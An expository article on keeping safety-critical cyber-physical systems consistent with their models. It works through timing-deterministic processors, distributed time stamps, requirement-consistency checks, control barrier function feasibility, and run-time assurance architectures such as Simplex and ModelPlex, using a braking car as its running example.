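Deadlines limit how late each event can happen but don't fix the order of events. In one of Lee's examples, one task has to switch a motor on within 21 milliseconds and another has to switch it off within 42. If the second task finishes after 10 milliseconds and the first after 20, both meet their deadlines, but the motor stays on.

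Because the model leaves out timing, a newer processor may run an aircraft's flight control software correctly but at a different speed. Aircraft makers that switched to one would have to repeat an expensive certification. Lee reports that they instead stockpile enough processors for an aircraft's whole production run, which may last 50 years. In 2006 he wrote that these processors all have to come from the same production line and the same masks, the stencils that define a chip's circuits.

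### Putting time into the program

Synchronous languages apply the chip designer's model to software. A program advances in steps, and within each step its components behave as if they all computed at once, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the processor runs them. Airbus uses such languages in flight control systems. Lee contrasts this with Toyota's software, in which tasks running at the same time changed shared variables without protection. The same inputs could then lead to many different behaviours that all counted as correct, too many for anyone to test. There is no conclusive evidence that this caused any of the unintended accelerations investigated.

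But a step of a synchronous program is correct however long it takes. The brake program could still take 5 milliseconds or 45, so engineers have to show separately that it finishes in time. The language Giotto goes further by giving each task a fixed execution time in the model, but Lee says it has not caught on widely.

PRET, a project that began at Berkeley in 2007, changes the processor. Lee explains the aim with a program that must send a command 42 milliseconds after a signal. No physical device can do this exactly, so he restates the requirement as 42,000 ticks of a microsecond clock, which a digital circuit can meet exactly. A C program on a modern processor can come close only if engineers take drastic measures, such as switching off the caches or buying a processor far faster than the job needs.

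An ordinary processor starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished, and must pause if the instruction needs a result that isn't ready. The first PRET processor avoids these pauses by taking instructions in turn from four threads, or separate sequences of instructions. Software, rather than cache hardware, selects the data kept in fast memory, and extra instructions let programmers control timing directly.

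With such a processor, an engineer could specify that the brake command leaves exactly 20 milliseconds after the measurement. The car would always travel 0.4 m in that time, which the engineer could add to the stopping distance. With the lorry at 25.5 m, the car would stop with 0.1 m to spare every time. The delay is longer than in the ordinary program's fastest run, but safety depends on the slowest run.

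Lee reports that the first PRET processor was nearly the same size as comparable 32-bit processors, and that it did more total work than a conventional one if the application kept all four threads busy. He gives no figures for either comparison. When only one thread has work to do, three of every four turns go unused. A later design, FlexPRET, reserves strict timing for the threads that need it and lets other threads use the spare turns. In 2015 Lee predicted that PRET processors would become widespread, but he called his group's projects "mere existence proofs" and expected that much more work would be needed before engineers used such models routinely.

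The largest saving might be in certification. If a program's timing is identical on new hardware, aircraft makers could certify the program once and stop stockpiling old processors.

### Two computers and two clocks

Many vehicles have several computers, and their clocks drift apart. Ptides, another Berkeley project (the P is silent), gives every measurement a time stamp from the local clock and makes each computer handle events in the order of their stamps. A computer therefore has to know when it can stop waiting for an earlier event from somewhere else. Ptides assumes that no message takes longer than *d* to arrive and that no two clocks differ by more than *e*. A computer can then safely handle an event stamped *t* once its own clock reads

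*t* + *d* + *e*

Suppose one computer in the car reads the radar, and another measures the car's speed and controls the brakes. Messages take at most 5 milliseconds, and the clocks agree to within 1 millisecond. The brake computer measures the speed when its clock reads 100 milliseconds, then waits until 106. Any radar message stamped below 100 left before the radar computer's clock reached 100, so it arrived before that clock reached 105. The brake computer's clock is at most 1 millisecond ahead, so if no such message has arrived by 106, none is on its way.

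The program now computes a brake command and gives it the timestamp 115. The actuator applies the command when the clock reaches 115, whether the calculation took 1 millisecond or 8. This requires a third assumption, that every calculation has a known maximum duration. That maximum is easier to establish on a PRET processor.

The drawback is that the brake computer waits for the worst case even when the radar message arrives early. The car travels 0.12 m during this 6-millisecond wait. Better clocks shorten the wait. According to Lee, the protocol that most computers on the Internet use keeps clocks within tens of milliseconds of each other, and an error of 30 milliseconds would by itself account for 0.6 m of travel. A newer protocol for local networks, IEEE 1588, keeps clocks within a few nanoseconds of each other, so inside a car almost all of the wait would come from the message delay.

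If an assumption fails, the computer can often detect it. Suppose a message stamped 98 arrives after the brake computer has handled the event stamped 100. Either the network was too slow or the clocks were too far apart. The computer can't determine which, but it can register a fault. A message that never arrives is harder to detect, unless one is due in every cycle. Engineers have to decide what happens after a fault. Google's Spanner, a database spread over many data centres that uses a similar technique, rejects the transaction, but a car can't undo braking that has already happened.

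Lingua Franca, a later open-source language from Lee's group, also processes events in the order of their time stamps. Programmers write the computations in ordinary languages such as C, so they don't need a special processor to use it. On an ordinary processor, however, they still have to find out how long each computation can take.

### Where determinism runs out

An engineer can reject a processor that doesn't match its model, but can't change the physical laws that govern the plant and its surroundings, such as a wet road. In the talk *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, Lee named three limits that no modelling technique can overcome: chaos, the continuum, and the incompleteness of determinism.

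In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If an error in an object's measured position doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about a metre in ten seconds. The model still has exactly one answer for each starting point, but nobody can measure the starting point precisely enough for the model's predictions to stay accurate for long.

The continuum is a problem because computers can't store most real numbers. Many programs represent time in floating point, which rounds the result of each addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two events that should both happen at 0.6 seconds can therefore happen one after the other in the model, and the order may matter, as it does for the motor. Lee proposes counting time in whole multiples of one fixed unit throughout the model. The Patriot battery counted whole tenths of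 a second, and lost accuracy only when its program converted the count. Whole units make sums exact, but two events less than one unit apart may still get the same time.

Lee's billiard-ball example shows why this can matter. Two balls of mass 1 approach a stationary ball of mass 2 from opposite sides, each at 1 m/s. Each collision conserves total momentum, and because no energy is lost, the two colliding balls move apart as fast as they came together. If the left ball arrives first, there are three collisions. The table gives velocities in m/s, with motion to the right as positive.

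| | Left ball | Middle ball | Right ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After the left ball hits the middle one | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| After the middle ball meets the right one | −1/3 | −4/9 | 11/9 |
| After the middle ball catches the left one | −13/27 | −10/27 | 11/9 |

Let τ be the time between the arrivals of the outer balls. If the left ball arrives first, the middle ball's final velocity is −10/27 for τ = 1 second, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so its limit as τ shrinks to zero is also −10/27. If the right ball arrives first, the limit is +10/27.

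Conservation of momentum and energy gives only two equations for three unknown velocities, so at τ = 0 it allows both limits. It also allows a third outcome, in which the outer balls bounce back at 1 m/s and the middle one doesn't move. When all three balls have the same mass, both limits give this third outcome and the difficulty disappears.

Lee suggests letting the model become nondeterministic at τ = 0 and allow either limiting outcome. Real balls compress and stay in contact for a short time, so for very small τ the collisions overlap and the result depends on the material. A more detailed model could describe this, but only with precise enough knowledge of the material and the timing. An engineer keeping a machine safe near such a collision would do better to prove it safe for the whole range of outcomes, including those between the two limits.

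### A flipped bit in a flight computer

Even digital logic sometimes fails to match its model. A stored bit is supposed to keep its value until the program changes it, but a single energetic particle can flip it without damaging the chip. Lee gives a short C procedure that limits a number to 1,000, adds 1,000 if it is positive, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. No correct run can raise the alarm, so a compiler may delete the check. But the check could catch a flipped sign bit.

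Engineers could instead use a model in which any part of memory may change at any moment, but Lee points out that they could then prove almost nothing. He prefers to keep the deterministic model and treat every departure from it as a fault that the design has to tolerate.

The A320 that pitched nose-down in October 2025 may have suffered such a fault. On 28 November EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. They had to do this before the aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July. It still bans L104 but accepts other approved versions as well as the older L103+. In the worst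 case, according to the directive, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

The directive describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and doesn't mention radiation. In a short notice about the directive, EASA is more definite about the software and refers to a susceptibility that an update had introduced. The American investigators' factual report, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), lists a concern with the computer's software design, again as a possible factor. The investigators were present when the manufacturer, Thales, examined the computers in France, but their report includes no findings from that examination. A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds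 that the dive probably happened while control was switching from one of these computers to another.

So the dive itself is well established, and the regulator attributes the weakness to a software update. The particle remains Airbus's inference.

A flipped bit leaves no damage to find, so disputes over whether a particle caused a failure can last. In 2008 a Qantas A330 dived twice, injuring many people on board. SIDC reports that Australian investigators considered a particle extremely unlikely to be the cause. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey who advised them, says in the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a particle was probably responsible.

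The repair supports Lee's advice to design for faults. Airlines could fix many of the computers by loading the older software, L103+, which did not change the hardware's exposure to particles. If a particle did cause the dive, the older software must tolerate a fault that the newer version did not.

These faults are frequent enough that designers have to account for them. SIDC cites a University of Surrey estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these errors, but Daniels notes that it doesn't protect the registers and caches inside the processor. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, he and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. When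 a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the other two.

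## The view that the model must always have an answer

Sending every brake command on time doesn't help when no command meets the rule, as when the lorry comes into view at 20 m. Some engineers therefore try to show, before a machine goes into use, that its model has an answer in every situation the machine can reach. They check written requirements for gaps and contradictions. When a controller solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, they try to keep the plant out of states where the problem is infeasible.

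### Missing cases and conflicts

The requirements for the A-7 aircraft's flight software consist largely of tables. In the simplest kind, each row covers one mode of the system and gives the conditions under which an output takes each of its values. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996) built a program that applies two tests to the conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ in each row. The symbol ∨ means "or".

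**Coverage:** *c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ is true in every situation, so no case is missing.

**Disjointness:** *c*ᵢ ∧ *c*ⱼ is never true for two different conditions, so the row never gives two outputs at once.

A brake table that covers only obstacles at least 25 m away fails the coverage test at 20 m. A table that commands full braking for near obstacles and half braking whenever a car is following closely fails the disjointness test.

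Two teams had already reviewed the A-7 document when Heitmeyer and her colleagues ran their program on it. The run took about four minutes. In 36 tables of the simple kind, the program reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real. All 17 were missing cases, and nine concerned a single variable whose third value the tables had left out. A reviewer can see a conflict by reading the table, but to notice a missing case, they have to know every value a variable can take. The document gave those values elsewhere or not at all.

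The program reported 57 conflicts in three larger tables, which have 700 rows in total and describe how the system changes from one mode to another. In one conflict, the same event could put the navigation system into either of two modes. Heitmeyer and colleagues think a few of the 57 are not errors, because some of the events may be physically impossible, which the program couldn't take into account.

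People find checks like these tedious. Certifying the shutdown software for the Darlington nuclear plant cost more than $40 million, and reviewers checked simple tables by hand in documents that weighed 40 kilograms.

### Requirements that collide later

Requirements with time limits can be compatible at first and conflict later. *rt-Inconsistency* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives an example with infrared lamps and a diagnostic request, a signal that starts a test. The two requirements, slightly simplified, are as follows.

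- If the request arrives while the lamps are off, they must not stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- The lamps must stay off while the request is present and for 6 seconds after it ends.

If the request lasts one second, a machine can meet both clauses by switching the lamps on after 8 seconds. If it lasts 6 seconds, the second clause requires the lamps to stay off for 12 seconds, but the first requires them to be on after 10. The machine can meet both clauses until the 10-second point, but then it has to break one.

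Ordinary consistency requires only that some run satisfies every requirement forever, and these two requirements meet that condition. Post and her colleagues call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent (for "real-time") if some finite history obeys all of them so far but cannot continue without violating at least one. To find such histories, they translate the requirements into timed automata and search for a state from which the run cannot continue.

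An engineer can repair the lamp requirements by weakening one of them, or by adding that a request lasts at most 3 seconds and doesn't return for at least 10. If the request comes from outside the machine, those additions are assumptions about the world, and somebody has to check that they are true.

Post and colleagues tested six sets of 9 to 17 requirements from car projects at Bosch. Engineers had reviewed all six sets thoroughly, and all were consistent in the ordinary sense. Three were rt-inconsistent, two were not, and the check of the sixth ran out of memory. To repair one set of ten requirements, the engineers deleted two, changed five and added seven.

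A later tool handled much larger sets of requirements. In *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019) applied it to the requirements for ten Bosch devices, which had between 26 and 701 each. It found 300 timing conflicts across eight of the devices, and nine requirements that could never take effect because of the others. Bosch classified 100 of these findings as major, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. It had not yet classified the rest, which involved requirements that newer ones had already replaced.

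If such a conflict stays in the specification, one part of the program may switch the lamps on while another switches them off, and the processor's schedule determines which command takes effect. Tests can easily miss this because the program behaves correctly when the timing is favourable.

The tool found no timing conflict in the largest set, but it checked timed requirements only two at a time, so it could have missed a conflict among three. In two of the other sets, 19 checks ran out of time. Engineers first had to translate the requirements from ordinary language, which took substantial effort and involved about 5,000 variables, though later changes usually took minutes. Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time*, argue that no general principle can settle whether this kind of work is practical, so companies need to find out case by case.

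### Realizability

A specification can be free of dead ends and still be impossible to implement. Suppose the car must start braking exactly one second before an obstacle comes into view, and at no other time. Some histories satisfy this, and any history that has satisfied it so far can continue to do so. But the machine can't control or foresee when obstacles will appear, so it can't guarantee that it will meet the specification. A specification is realizable if some machine could meet it whatever the environment does, using only what has happened so far.

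Realizability checkers treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the machine chooses the outputs. The specification is realizable if the machine has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing outputs that meets every requirement whatever the inputs.

NASA's open-source tool FRET checks whether a system could meet all the requirements that engineers write for it in structured English, whatever inputs the environment sends. Suppose one requirement tells an autopilot to switch to standby when the pilot takes control and to stay there for five clock ticks. Another tells it to reach a different mode within five ticks when a second signal arrives. An autopilot can easily meet either requirement alone, but it can't meet both if the two signals arrive together. An engineer then has to decide which signal takes priority, or establish that they never coincide.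 To save computing time, FRET splits the requirements into groups that can't affect each other and checks each group separately. NASA has used it on the requirements for a concept aircraft that lifts off vertically and then cruises on wings.

### Control barrier functions

For controllers, the equivalent of a missing case is a state in which no allowed command meets the constraints. The safety filter that finds no brake command for the lorry at 20 m relies on a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the plant's state that is zero or positive in the states the engineer counts as safe and negative in all others. It must also satisfy a condition on how fast it can fall. In every safe state, at least one allowed input *u* must give

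d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as γ*h* with a positive γ. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, so the condition says that *h* must not fall any further. A controller that always picks such an input never leaves the safe set.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, explain why *h* is allowed to fall. Earlier versions of the condition required d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 everywhere. With *h* = *d* − *v*²/16, the car would have to brake fully even with the lorry 200 m away, because anything less makes *h* smaller. The newer condition avoids this by letting *h* shrink while it is still large.

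To stay as close as possible to the other controller's command, the car's filter solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ½(*u* − *u*(desired))²

subject to *u* ≥ 8(1 − γ*h*/*v*) and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 8

Engineers call this a quadratic program because it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints, and solvers handle it quickly. When the lorry is at 30 m, the lower bound is 6 m/s², so the filter raises a cruise control's command of 2 m/s² to 6 m/s² and leaves a command of 7 m/s² unchanged.

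Without the brake limit of 8, this program would have a solution in every state where the car is moving. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* that some earlier work left out the input limit, so its controllers could command more than the actuator can deliver. With the limit, there may be no safe command that the brakes can deliver.

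For the car, the program has no solution only when *h* is negative, because full braking keeps *h* constant. This works because the 16 in the formula for *h* is twice the strongest braking. With a less careful choice of *h*, the program can have no solution even when the car could still stop.

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2022), in *Sufficient conditions for feasibility of optimal control problems using Control Barrier Functions*, show the problem in adaptive cruise control, with a constraint that starts from the distance alone. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so they apply the barrier condition twice. For a stationary lorry, without air resistance, and with the same setting *p* in both steps, the constraint becomes

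*u* ≥ 2*pv* − *p*²*d*

With *p* = 1, the constraint requires a car at 20 m/s that first detects the lorry at 30 m to slow at 40 − 30, or 10 m/s². This is more than the brakes can deliver, so the program has no solution, although full braking would stop the car with 5 m to spare. If the car had detected the lorry from further away, the constraint would have taken effect at 40 m and never required more than about 7.4 m/s².

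With *p* = 2, the constraint requires no braking until the lorry is 20 m away. About 0.13 seconds later it requires more than 8 m/s², and the program becomes infeasible. By then the collision is already unavoidable, because the car needed to start braking at 25 m. The program had a solution in every cycle before it became infeasible, and the controller used it each time.

### Keeping the next problem solvable

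Engineers have tried several ways to keep the optimization program from having no solution. Xiao and colleagues, for example, add a constraint that keeps the car out of states where the next program would have none. They design this constraint so that it never conflicts with the existing ones.

Zeng and colleagues instead make the limit on how fast *h* may fall adjustable. They replace α(*h*) with ωα(*h*) and optimize ω together with the input, with a penalty for moving ω away from its usual value. Strictly inside the safe set, where *h* is positive, a large enough ω weakens the constraint as much as necessary, so the program always has a solution there.

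This works at any single moment, but it doesn't keep the car inside the set. Suppose the engineer's rule is to stay at least one second's travel from the lorry, so *h* = *d* − *v*. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the lorry, *h* is 10, and the constraint is *u* ≥ 20 − 10ω. This requires 10 m/s² with ω = 1 and nothing with ω = 2. At the same speed and 20 m from the lorry, *h* is zero, so ω has no effect and the constraint requires 20 m/s².

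In model predictive control, the controller plans its commands several steps ahead in every cycle, applies the first one, and then makes a new plan from new measurements. Engineers call such a controller recursively feasible if, whenever its planning problem has a solution and it applies the first command of that solution, the next planning problem has a solution too.

Planning only a short way ahead doesn't ensure this. If the car plans half a second ahead at 20 m/s, it looks 10 m ahead, and any plan that avoids the lorry for that half-second counts as valid. The planning problem therefore has solutions until the lorry is about 9 m away, when the car is already much too close to stop.

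Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a simulated car that can slow at 10 m/s² and plans in steps of 0.1 seconds. They compare the states where the planning problem has a solution now with those from which it will always have one. When the plan has few steps, the first set includes states where a crash is certain but lies beyond the end of the plan. The controller also brakes too late, so it crashes from some states where it could have stopped. The two sets become more alike as the plan gets longer, and at ten steps they are almost the same. Ten steps cover one second, in which this car can stop only from 10 m/s or less, so a faster car would need a longer plan.

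A short plan is enough if it has to end well. Suppose every plan must end at a speed from which the car can still stop before the lorry. In the next cycle, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add full braking at the end, so at least one valid plan exists. The added braking is always sufficient because of the following calculation. If the car brakes fully for *t* seconds, it travels *vt* − 4*t*², and its stopping distance becomes

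(*v* − 8*t*)²/16 = *v*²/16 − *vt* + 4*t*²

The distance to the lorry and the stopping distance have shrunk by the same amount, so a car that could stop in time before those *t* seconds can still do so after them.

Yang and colleagues also studied controllers that learn by trial and error instead of solving a problem in each cycle. After ten rounds of training, the learned controller crashed when starting from many high-speed states, but after 10,000 rounds it stayed safe from nearly every starting state where safety was possible. The intermediate versions are therefore a poor choice for a real car, even if the final one is good.

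Machine learning can also help find the dangerous states in advance. In their 2025 tutorial *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras sample many states near an obstacle and test whether the program has a solution in each. They train a classifier to separate the states with a solution from those without, then add the learned boundary as a further constraint. The method suits obstacles of known shape whose position the robot discovers only as it moves. Its guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy between the sampled states, so they retrain it repeatedly.

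Instead of sampling, Isaly, Ghanbarpour and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility and Continuity of Feedback Controllers*, express the constraints as polynomials and try to write the relevant ones as sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every *x*. One such calculation covers infinitely many states and can be done before anyone switches the machine on. If the plant's equations aren't polynomials, engineers have to approximate or bound them first.

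### What the guarantee costs in speed

None of these methods help the car at 20 m/s when the lorry backs out of a driveway 20 m ahead. Until then, the planning problem contained no lorry, and driving on was a valid solution. Recursive feasibility assumes that the next problem has the same constraints as the current one, but the lorry has just added a constraint.

The engineer can make the guarantee cover new obstacles by treating the edge of the car's view as if an obstacle were already there. If the car can see 20 m, it must always be able to stop within 20 m:

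*v*²/16 ≤ 20, so *v* ≤ √320, or about 17.9 m/s

At 64 km/h (17.9 m/s), full braking stops the car just short of a stationary obstacle that appears 20 m ahead, so the braking problem always has a solution. A ten-kilometre drive takes about a minute longer than at 72 km/h.

The safe speed falls as the view gets shorter. If a parked van hides everything more than 5 m ahead, the limit is √80, or 8.9 m/s. If a child could step out 2 m ahead, it is 5.7 m/s, which is about 20 km/h. If something could appear directly in front of the bumper, only a stationary car is safe. Platzer's robot avoided narrow doorways for a similar reason.

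So the engineer has to decide how close a new obstacle can appear, which can't be calculated from the car's brakes. Assuming that obstacles appear at least 20 m away may be justified on a road with a fence along it, but not on a street with parked cars. Where a justified assumption would make the car too slow to be useful, the engineer has to accept that the rule "never hit the obstacle" will sometimes be impossible to follow, and specify what the car does then.

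### Soft constraints and dropped ones

The usual method is to turn some constraints into soft constraints, which the controller may break at a penalty. Ames and colleagues soften only the performance constraints. Their cruise control may fall short of the desired speed, but it may not break the distance rule. This removes conflicts between speed and safety, but the distance rule can still conflict with the limited strength of the brakes.

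If the engineer softens the safety rule as well, the program always has a solution. Isaly and colleagues point out that it then no longer guarantees safety. How badly it fails depends on the cost the engineer chose. With the lorry at 20 m and γ = 1, the filter's constraint demands 10 m/s². Let the program fall short of this by an amount δ, at a cost *w*δ², with no braking as the desired command:

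minimise ½*u*² + *w*δ²

subject to *u* ≥ 10 − δ and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 8

The solution is *u* = 20*w*/(1 + 2*w*), capped at 8. With *w* = 2 or more, the car brakes fully. With *w* = 1, it brakes at 6.7 m/s², and if it kept to that rate it would hit the lorry at 11.5 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s under full braking. With *w* = 0.1, it would brake at 1.7 m/s² and hit at 18.3 m/s. None of these commands looks wrong from outside, and the solver reports success, whereas a solver that finds no solution reports a failure. Engineers who use soft constraints should therefore have the program record δ.

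Xiao and colleagues suggest another method, which is to rank the safety rules and relax them in order of priority when several conflict, provided the priorities are known. For example, the rule about the lorry could outrank the rule against hard braking when another car is close behind. The car would then brake hard for a lorry at 30 m, because it would need 50 m to stop with half braking. At 20 m, the car can't meet the top rule even if it ignores every other one, so the ranking also needs a quantity to reduce, such as the speed of impact.

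A controller can also drop some soft constraints and enforce the rest. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with penalising violations. Suppose passenger comfort and the car behind each limit braking to 2 m/s², but the lorry requires 8. A program that minimises the sum of the squared violations commands 4 m/s² and breaks all three constraints. If it instead drops either the lorry constraint or the other two, it can fully satisfy the rest.

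Finding the largest set of constraints that can hold together is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. With 20 soft constraints there are about a million combinations, and each further constraint doubles the number. The problem is hard for machines with many inputs, such as a robot with several joints. For a car that can only brake, each linear constraint sets a minimum or maximum braking level, and a program can try each of these levels.

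Rousseas and colleagues therefore look for good choices instead of the best one. They start from Farkas' lemma, the theorem that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. For the lorry at 20 m, the constraints are −*u* ≤ −10 and *u* ≤ 8, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2. From the lemma they derive a measure of how much each constraint contributes to the conflict, and use it to decide which to drop. In simulations, their methods performed about as well as existing ones with less computation.

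The largest set is not necessarily the safest. In the example with three rules, it consists of the two that limit braking, so a program that only counts rules would drop the rule about the lorry. Rousseas and colleagues prevent this by marking some constraints as hard, meaning the program may never drop them. But they assume that the hard constraints can always be satisfied together. At 20 m, the brake limit and the rule about the lorry can't be. Since the brake limit is physical, the rule about the lorry has to be soft.

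### Margins for an imperfect model

Critics who hold that a proof covers only the model can object here too, because a guarantee that the program always has a solution is a theorem about equations. At 17.9 m/s, a car needs the full 20 m to stop for an obstacle that appears 20 m ahead, assuming its brakes deliver 8 m/s². If they deliver only 7.9 m/s², *h* turns negative as soon as the car starts braking, and from then on the filter's program has no solution. The car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s even with the brakes fully on. Written requirements can likewise pass every test for gaps and conflicts and still omit something like the moon over Thule.

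Isaly and colleagues address part of this by building uncertainty into the model. For each state and command, their model gives a set of possible motions instead of one, and the barrier condition must hold for the worst of them. If the real plant always moves in one of these ways, the guarantee applies to it, even though nobody knows which.

For the car, this means using the weakest braking, the longest delay and the largest measuring error that the engineer considers possible. The table shows how the speed limit for a 20 m view falls as the engineer adds each allowance to the ones above it.

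| Allowance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| None (braking of exactly 8 m/s²) | 17.9 m/s |
| Braking as weak as 7 m/s² | 16.7 m/s |
| Obstacle up to 1 m closer than measured | 16.3 m/s |
| Delay of one 50-millisecond cycle | 16.0 m/s |

Together, the three allowances reduce the speed by about a tenth. That reduction is well worth accepting to cover errors that engineers can measure and bound, such as delays and worn brake pads.

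A fixed speed limit works less well for rare conditions. Covering a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² lowers the limit to 13.5 m/s, and covering ice that allows 1 m/s² lowers it to 6.1 m/s (22 km/h) all year. Most designers would leave ice out, which makes the guarantee false on ice, even though the program may have a solution in every cycle until the car has to brake. A car that could tell a dry road from an icy one while driving would need the lower limit only on ice.

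## The view that the model should be checked while the system runs

Some engineers expect any model to fail somewhere, as the braking car's model does on ice, so they build the machine to detect the failure and respond. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether the world still fits the model. If it doesn't, or if the main controller's next command would be dangerous, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

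### When Simplex switches

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known version, Simplex, in the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha's supervision, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In the braking car, the main controller might be a neural network that drives smoothly but that nobody can verify. The fallback controller applies the brakes fully. A decision module chooses between them in every cycle. Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the decision module.

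The decision module has to act before the car is about to break the rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The module therefore has to keep the car in recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states that meet all the safety constraints and from which the fallback controller keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. For the braking car, they are the states where *h* = *d* − *v*²/16, the distance left over after full braking, is not negative.

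Let R be the set of recoverable states, *x* the current state, *u* the command that the main controller proposes, and *T* the length of a cycle. The decision module lets *u* through only if

every state that the plant can reach from *x* under *u* within time *T* is in R

and otherwise gives control to the fallback. A car that starts in R is then still in R at the next decision, when the fallback can take over if necessary.

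To avoid predicting the effect of each command, engineers often work out how far the state can move towards the edge of R in one cycle. The module then switches to the fallback whenever the state is closer to the edge than that. For the car, the distance to the edge is *h*. If the neural network can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s², *h* falls by at most 1.25*v* per second, which is 25 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s. In a 50-millisecond cycle, *h* can therefore fall by 1.25 m, so the fallback takes over when the lorry is about 26.3 m away.

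If the module returns control as soon as the state is far enough from the edge, the brakes may switch on and off rapidly. Suppose *h* is 1.24 m at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes for one cycle, which leaves *h* unchanged but reduces the speed to 19.6 m/s and the required margin to 1.225 m. The neural network regains control and accelerates, and the fallback takes over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this with a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control so that the system can settle. Switching too often can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

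For complicated machines, engineers often can't write down R as a formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle. The simulated manoeuvre has to meet the safety constraints throughout and end in a condition that the fallback can maintain, such as standing still or, for an aircraft, flying in a circle. Changes are also easier to make, because engineers can update the simulated model without recalculating R. But the simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so it can miss a violation between two of them unless engineers add a margin.

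### Checks that finish a proof

The Simplex decision module mainly guards against bad commands. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) also checks whether the plant behaves as its model predicts. It derives its run-time checks from a model that engineers have already proved safe in Platzer's logic of hybrid programs.

The main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and now contains 99.5. The controller sets the flow at least once a second, so the model allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second, which would at most fill the tank by the next decision.

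A monitor for the safety rule itself would be easy to build but would warn too late, because at 100 litres the tank is already overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can often stop when a check fails and try something else. A car that monitors only whether it is at least a foot from other cars can't undo the movement that brought it too close.

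ModelPlex therefore asks whether some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. A theorem prover works on this statement before anyone switches the machine on. It can't finish the proof, because the answer depends on measurements that don't exist yet. What remains is a set of simple formulas, and these become the monitor. For the tank they include

new level = old level + flow × time elapsed

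along with the limits on flow, level and time. The machine inserts its measurements in every cycle, which takes little computation, and so completes the proof for the run it is actually on.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of check.

| Check | What it tests | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the proposed command | The command is safe as long as the plant follows the model | The fallback command replaces it before it has any effect |
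| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change between two measurements | The current state is one that the proof covers, so it is safe | The proof no longer applies, and the fallback starts |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the command stays safe under every disturbance up to a stated size | The system stays safe until the next cycle, if the disturbance is no larger | The fallback command replaces it |

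With 99.5 litres in the tank, the controller monitor accepts an inflow of 0.4 litres per second. If the valve sticks and lets in 0.8, the level after a second is 100.3 litres instead of 99.9. The model monitor detects the difference, but by then the tank has overflowed. Suppose the engineer knows the real inflow can exceed the command by up to 0.2. The prediction monitor then rejects 0.4, since the level could reach 100.1, and accepts nothing above 0.3. If the excess is never more than 0.2, the tank can't overflow before the next measurement.

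A failed controller monitor is therefore the easiest to deal with, because the system has not yet acted on the bad command. When a model monitor fails, something unexpected has already happened in the world, but the state is still safe if the prediction monitor passed in the previous cycle and the disturbance stayed within its bound. Without such a bound, Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee only that the system will try to limit the harm as early as possible. They also say that engineers should revise the model if its monitor fails often.

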